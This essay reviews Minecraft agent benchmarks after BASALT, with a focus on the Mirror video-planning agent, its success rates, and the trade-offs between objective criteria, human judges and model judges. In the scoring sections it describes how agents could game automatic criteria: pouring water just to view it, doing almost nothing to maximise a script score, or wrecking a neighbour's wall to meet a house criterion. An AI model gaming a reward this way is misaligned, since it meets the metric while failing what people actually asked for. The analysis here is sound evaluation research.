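The 2022 contest seems to have been the last BASALT competition. The full competition programmes of NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2026) include no Minecraft contest, and NeurIPS (2024) and NeurIPS (2025) list none under reinforcement learning, where BASALT would have belonged. BASALT's organisers instead released BEDD, which lets researchers test an agent on the tasks at any time.

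Later Minecraft benchmarks have far more tasks than BASALT. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2024) offer more than 6,000 in *MineLand* and count five in the 2022 version of MineRL (probably the four BASALT tasks and the diamond shovel). Benchmarks of this size depend on automatic scoring. In MineLand, 4,499 tasks have a success criterion that a program can check, while 1,536 "creative" tasks have none.

In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (October 2026), Ryu, Chen and colleagues compared Mirror, a new agent from MIT, with nine other agents and with people on all four BASALT tasks. They trained Mirror partly on the BASALT demonstrations. For the 2022 entries, they used the recorded attempts in BEDD, but they did not use BEDD's 3,049 human comparisons.

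### How Mirror learns to act

Mirror splits the policy into two networks. A video planner takes the recent frames and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, as a skilled player might see them. An action model then predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. It does the same job as the network that OpenAI used to label online videos for VPT, but it needs no recorded actions, because it learns by playing:

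1. The planner generates a short video that continues from the frames the agent has actually seen.
2. The action model predicts the actions that would produce this video.
3. The program sometimes adds random noise to these actions and carries them out in the game.
4. The game returns the frames that really followed.
5. The action model trains to predict the actions it carried out from those real frames.

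Training maximises

Σ log p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, o_{t+1})

where a_t is the action the agent carried out and o_{t+1} is the frame that the game returned, whatever the planner had generated. This makes failed attempts useful. Suppose the planner generates a left turn but the action model chooses to jump. The agent has not followed the plan, but it has recorded a correct example of what jumping looks like on the screen.

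The noise prevents the action model from training only on its own predictions, which would eventually lead it to predict the same action in every situation. The noise also helps the agent complete steps it has never completed before. When the agent first has to mine a block, the action model can't yet predict which button to hold. The planner keeps generating a video of the block breaking, and the agent keeps failing until the noise happens to supply the right action. The action model then learns from that success. An agent that explored purely at random would first have to reach the block by chance.

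On the BASALT tasks, Mirror's action model needed only five hours of play, or 360,000 steps. The planner decides what to do next, so the action model only has to work out which action connects two pictures. This is much easier than discovering what to do from a reward.

All the information about the task therefore comes from the planner, a video model from the chip company NVIDIA with 14 billion parameters. Ryu and colleagues first trained it on about 2,900 hours of the recordings that OpenAI had commissioned for VPT. They then trained a separate version for each BASALT task on videos of people doing that task. These versions received no written instructions and learned the goal from the videos alone, although the researchers used recorded mouse positions to add the pointer to the game's menus, where the VPT videos leave it out.

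Pressing Escape ends an attempt but is not visible on the screen, so the researchers trained the planner to generate a grey frame wherever a player had pressed it.

After several failed attempts at one step, the planner often generated a video of the next. To stop it from skipping steps, they compared the planner for the task with one trained on broader data, and shifted the generated video further towards what is specific to the task. The planner also needed a long record of earlier frames, because with a short one it often repeated the same failed behaviour.

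The design closely resembles the "GPT-3 for Minecraft" that Shah suggested in 2021, except that Shah wanted designers to describe each task in a caption. Ryu and colleagues tested captions separately, with a planner that accepts text. They gave Mirror ten simple instructions, such as climbing a hill or chopping down a tree, with ten attempts of 30 seconds each. Mirror succeeded in 64 percent of attempts, compared with 3 percent for a cloned policy that also took text. It chopped down the tree every time but never lit a cave with torches. The tasks in the BASALT descriptions are much more demanding than any of these instructions.

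### Success rates on the four tasks

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| GoUp | 36 | 36 | 18 | 91 |
| Mirror | 82 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror, action model trained on recorded actions | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| UniTeam | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STEVE-1 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GROOT | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
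| OpenHA | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KAIROS | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning baseline | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VIPER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STEVE-1, GROOT, OpenHA and JARVIS-VLA are newer Minecraft models that follow instructions. VIPER trains an agent without recorded actions. It rewards the agent when a video model assigns a high probability to what appears on the agent's screen.

Ryu and colleagues used the 11 test worlds from 2022 for each task. The agents' percentages are consistent with one attempt per world, so 36 percent would mean four successes. The human figure of 95 percent is consistent with 21 successes in 22 attempts, which would be one attempt in each world by each of the two human players in BEDD.

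According to the paper's abstract, Mirror outperforms methods that use hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. In the main text, the paper claims only that Mirror beats the methods without such knowledge, and the table supports this version. Mirror did much better than GoUp at finding caves and tied with it on waterfalls, but GoUp succeeded twice at pens and ten times at houses, while Mirror never succeeded at either. Over all 44 attempts, GoUp had 20 successes and Mirror had 13.

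GoUp, a 2022 agent that relied heavily on scripts, still had the best overall record in this comparison. This is further evidence against Shah's prediction about handwritten behaviour, although GoUp also relied on trained image networks.

Ryu and colleagues also believe that Mirror is the first agent to make waterfalls through learned behaviour alone. Obsidian, which learned by imitation, may have done so in 2021, but it used that year's simpler controls, and its success rate is unknown. The KAIROS in the table appears to be the team's 2022 entry, not the scripted agent that won in 2021.

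The agents failed at waterfalls in different ways. UniTeam, KAIROS and the cloning baseline drifted into situations unlike those in the demonstrations, a problem that Ross and colleagues had analysed for cloned policies. The four instruction-following models had trouble following the task description, and VIPER barely learned the controls. GoUp could place the water but froze if it ended up underwater, because its scripts did not cover that situation. Mirror swam out, as people do in the recordings. The 2021 KAIROS agent had needed a special script to swim out.

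### How far the results can be trusted

With only 11 attempts per task, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11 and 69 percent. If Mirror and UniTeam were equally good at waterfalls, all four of their combined successes would go to Mirror about once in 22 times. The evidence for Mirror's advantage is stronger when the other learned agents are included, since the eight of them failed in all 88 attempts. Mirror's lead over UniTeam on the cave task is less certain because it is only two attempts.

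Training the action model on recorded human actions gave Mirror only one more success on each of the two tasks it could do. The cloning baseline also had recorded actions, yet it never completed the waterfall task. Mirror's advantage therefore probably comes from the planner. But the planner is 28 times as large as VPT, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from planning in video and how much from the size of the network. A fair test would compare Mirror with a cloned policy of the same size, trained on the same recordings.

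Mirror would also have exceeded the contest's limits on computation. The first stage of the planner's training took about 4,700 GPU hours, on much faster hardware than the contest used, while the 2022 teams had 96 hours for all four tasks. The teams started from VPT, which had also taken a lot of computation to train, but they could not bring in a better Minecraft model of their own. The table shows what each agent can do, but it is not a fair comparison of methods.

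Mirror may have failed at building houses partly because its runs were too short. The demonstrations average six and a half minutes, and the researchers ran the planner for only about five. The planner's image compression also nearly erases the normal mouse pointer, which players need when they craft planks and doors in the menus. Ryu and colleagues drew a larger pointer to get around this in a separate experiment on finding diamonds. Neither explanation applies to the animal pen, where the demonstrations average two minutes and the player starts with fences and gates.

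Mirror learns from demonstrations, as most of the earlier entries did, and uses no comparisons or corrections, so it provides little evidence about the forms of human feedback that BASALT's organisers most wanted to see. It does show that an agent can learn parts of a task from video of people doing it, without a record of which keys they pressed. Such video is much easier to find than recordings with actions, although the BASALT demonstrations that Mirror used came from paid players.

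### Objective criteria instead of judges

Ryu and colleagues kept BEDD's test worlds but replaced the human judges that its rules require with objective criteria, which they considered fairer. On the cave task, an agent succeeds if it enters a cave or a ravine. On the waterfall task, it must place water from its bucket and end the attempt with the waterfall visible in the last frame. Ryu and colleagues give no criterion for pens or houses, so GoUp's 91 percent on the house task is hard to interpret.

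Ryu and colleagues' two stated criteria are close to the yes-or-no questions on the 2022 judges' form, but they leave out its comparative questions about location, appearance and human-likeness.

This makes results much easier to compare, because a laboratory can score a new agent on the same worlds without paying for judges or worrying that its judges differ from those of 2022. Unlike a TrueSkill rating, a success rate also indicates whether an agent can do the task at all. UniTeam came second in the 2022 contest, but its success rate was above zero on only one of the four tasks.

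The next table directly compares the two ways of scoring GoUp, with 0 percent set at the level of the cloning baseline and 100 percent at the average of the human players. The right-hand column uses the normalised scores from 2022.

| Task | GoUp's position by success rate | GoUp's position by the judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 13% | 28% |
| Make a waterfall | 36% | 60% |
| Pen up animals | 19% | 18% |
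| Build a house | 91% | 56% |

Some of these differences could be noise, and ratings are not proportional to success rates. But the waterfall and house results have plausible explanations.

The 2022 judges thought that GoUp made waterfalls about as often as the human players did. Ryu and colleagues took GoUp's attempts from the same collection of recordings, but they counted four successes in 11 attempts for GoUp and success every time for the humans. The results probably differ because their objective criterion requires the agent to finish with a view of the waterfall for its picture. An agent that pours the water and then freezes beneath it fails, as does one that makes no waterfall, but a judge comparing the two attempts would still tend to prefer the first.

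On the house task, GoUp apparently built something that counted as a house in 10 of the 11 worlds, but the judges still rated the human players far higher. A crude house and a good one both count as houses, but judges who compare the two will choose the good one almost every time, which keeps the ratings far apart.

The criteria therefore leave out much of what the task descriptions require. A trickle over a one-block ledge counts as much as a tall waterfall in a beautiful valley. Milani and colleagues had warned about this problem in 2023. If the house criterion is only that a house is standing, an agent can also meet it after tearing down a neighbour's wall or using sandstone in a village of oak.

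The cave criterion does not require the agent to recognise the cave and stop there, which the organisers had considered the main difficulty. An agent that wandered into a cave and out again without ending its attempt would succeed under the criterion as stated. Mirror's 82 percent shows that it reaches caves, but not how often it recognises them.

Ryu and colleagues also made an allowance for Mirror on the waterfall task. If the planner generated a grey frame before the agent had moved for one second, they ignored the frame and let the attempt continue. The 2022 agents' attempts, however, ended if they pressed Escape too early. The effect is probably small, but one extra success raises a score by nine percentage points.

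### Which tasks were impossible to score automatically?

The criteria for finding a cave and for a bare waterfall each fit in one sentence. This supports the distinction between tasks that are hard to define and tasks that are easy to define but whose success is hard to recognise from an image, such as finding a cave.

Even an objective criterion can be hard to check automatically. BEDD contains videos of the old agents but not the positions of the blocks around them, so somebody has to watch the recordings or train a network to recognise caves and waterfalls. For a new agent, a program could check the criterion using data from the game, which BEDD's rules allow during development.

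The waterfall criterion could still fail as a reward, because an agent trained on it could learn to pour its bucket onto the ground in front of it, look at the water and end the attempt. Mirror could not have learned this trick because it never trained on the criterion.

Being able to score agents quickly on public test worlds also makes it easy to tune an agent to the criterion, which BASALT's organisers had objected to in 2021. Researchers could limit this by developing on other worlds and scoring on the 11 test worlds only once.

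### Machine judges and references

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can score what a simple criterion leaves out. Yu and colleagues use one for MineLand's construction tasks, in which agents receive a picture of a building or a scene and have to reproduce it in Minecraft. The model scores the result from 1 to 5 for how closely it resembles the picture, and people score it by the same criteria.

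The picture makes the judge's job easier because the judge has to decide how similar two buildings are, whereas a BASALT judge has to decide whether a house is good without a model answer. The method might still work for part of the house task, with pictures of neighbouring houses as a reference for the village's style. It would be less useful for the waterfall task, since beautiful waterfalls can look different from each other.

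Having both people and a model score the buildings also lets researchers measure how well the two agree. The useful test is whether the model ranks individual buildings as people do. Similar averages are not enough, because a model that gave every building a 3 could match the human average exactly without being able to tell good buildings from bad ones.

MineLand has another task that shows how easily an automatic score for open-ended work can go wrong. The agents receive a script and have to act it out. Let S be the list of actions in the script and A the list of actions that the agent performed. A program finds L, the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates

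score = L / |S| + L / |A|

where |S| and |A| are the lengths of the lists. The first term rewards completeness, and the second penalises actions that do not belong in the play.

Suppose the script has five actions. An agent that performs four of them in the right order, along with four unnecessary ones, scores 4/5 + 4/8 = 1.3. An agent that performs one correct action and then stands still scores 1/5 + 1/1 = 1.2. The scores are nearly the same, although an audience would see most of the play from the first agent and almost none of it from the second. An agent trained on this sum could learn that doing very little is safe. Yu and colleagues also have people rate each performance from 1 to 5, including how natural and engaging it is, and such an agent should get low ratings.

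Other recent work has focused on Minecraft tasks that are easier to check. *MineEvolve* (2026) uses 70 tasks from MCU, a 2025 Minecraft benchmark. All 70 involve making items, which range from wooden tools to diamond equipment. The agent plans with a language model and stores lessons from its successes and failures. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, it completed 55 percent of the tasks overall and 40 percent of the harder ones. Unlike a BASALT agent, it receives information about the state of the game as well as images.

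The agent in *MineEvolve* measures its progress with a handwritten score that combines how far it has moved, how its inventory has changed, and task-specific signs, such as whether an item is being smelted. If the score is too low and the step is unfinished, the program marks the agent as stuck and revises the plan. This score suits *MineEvolve* because each of its tasks ends with a particular item. It could show that a BASALT agent had stopped placing blocks, but not that its house was in the wrong style.
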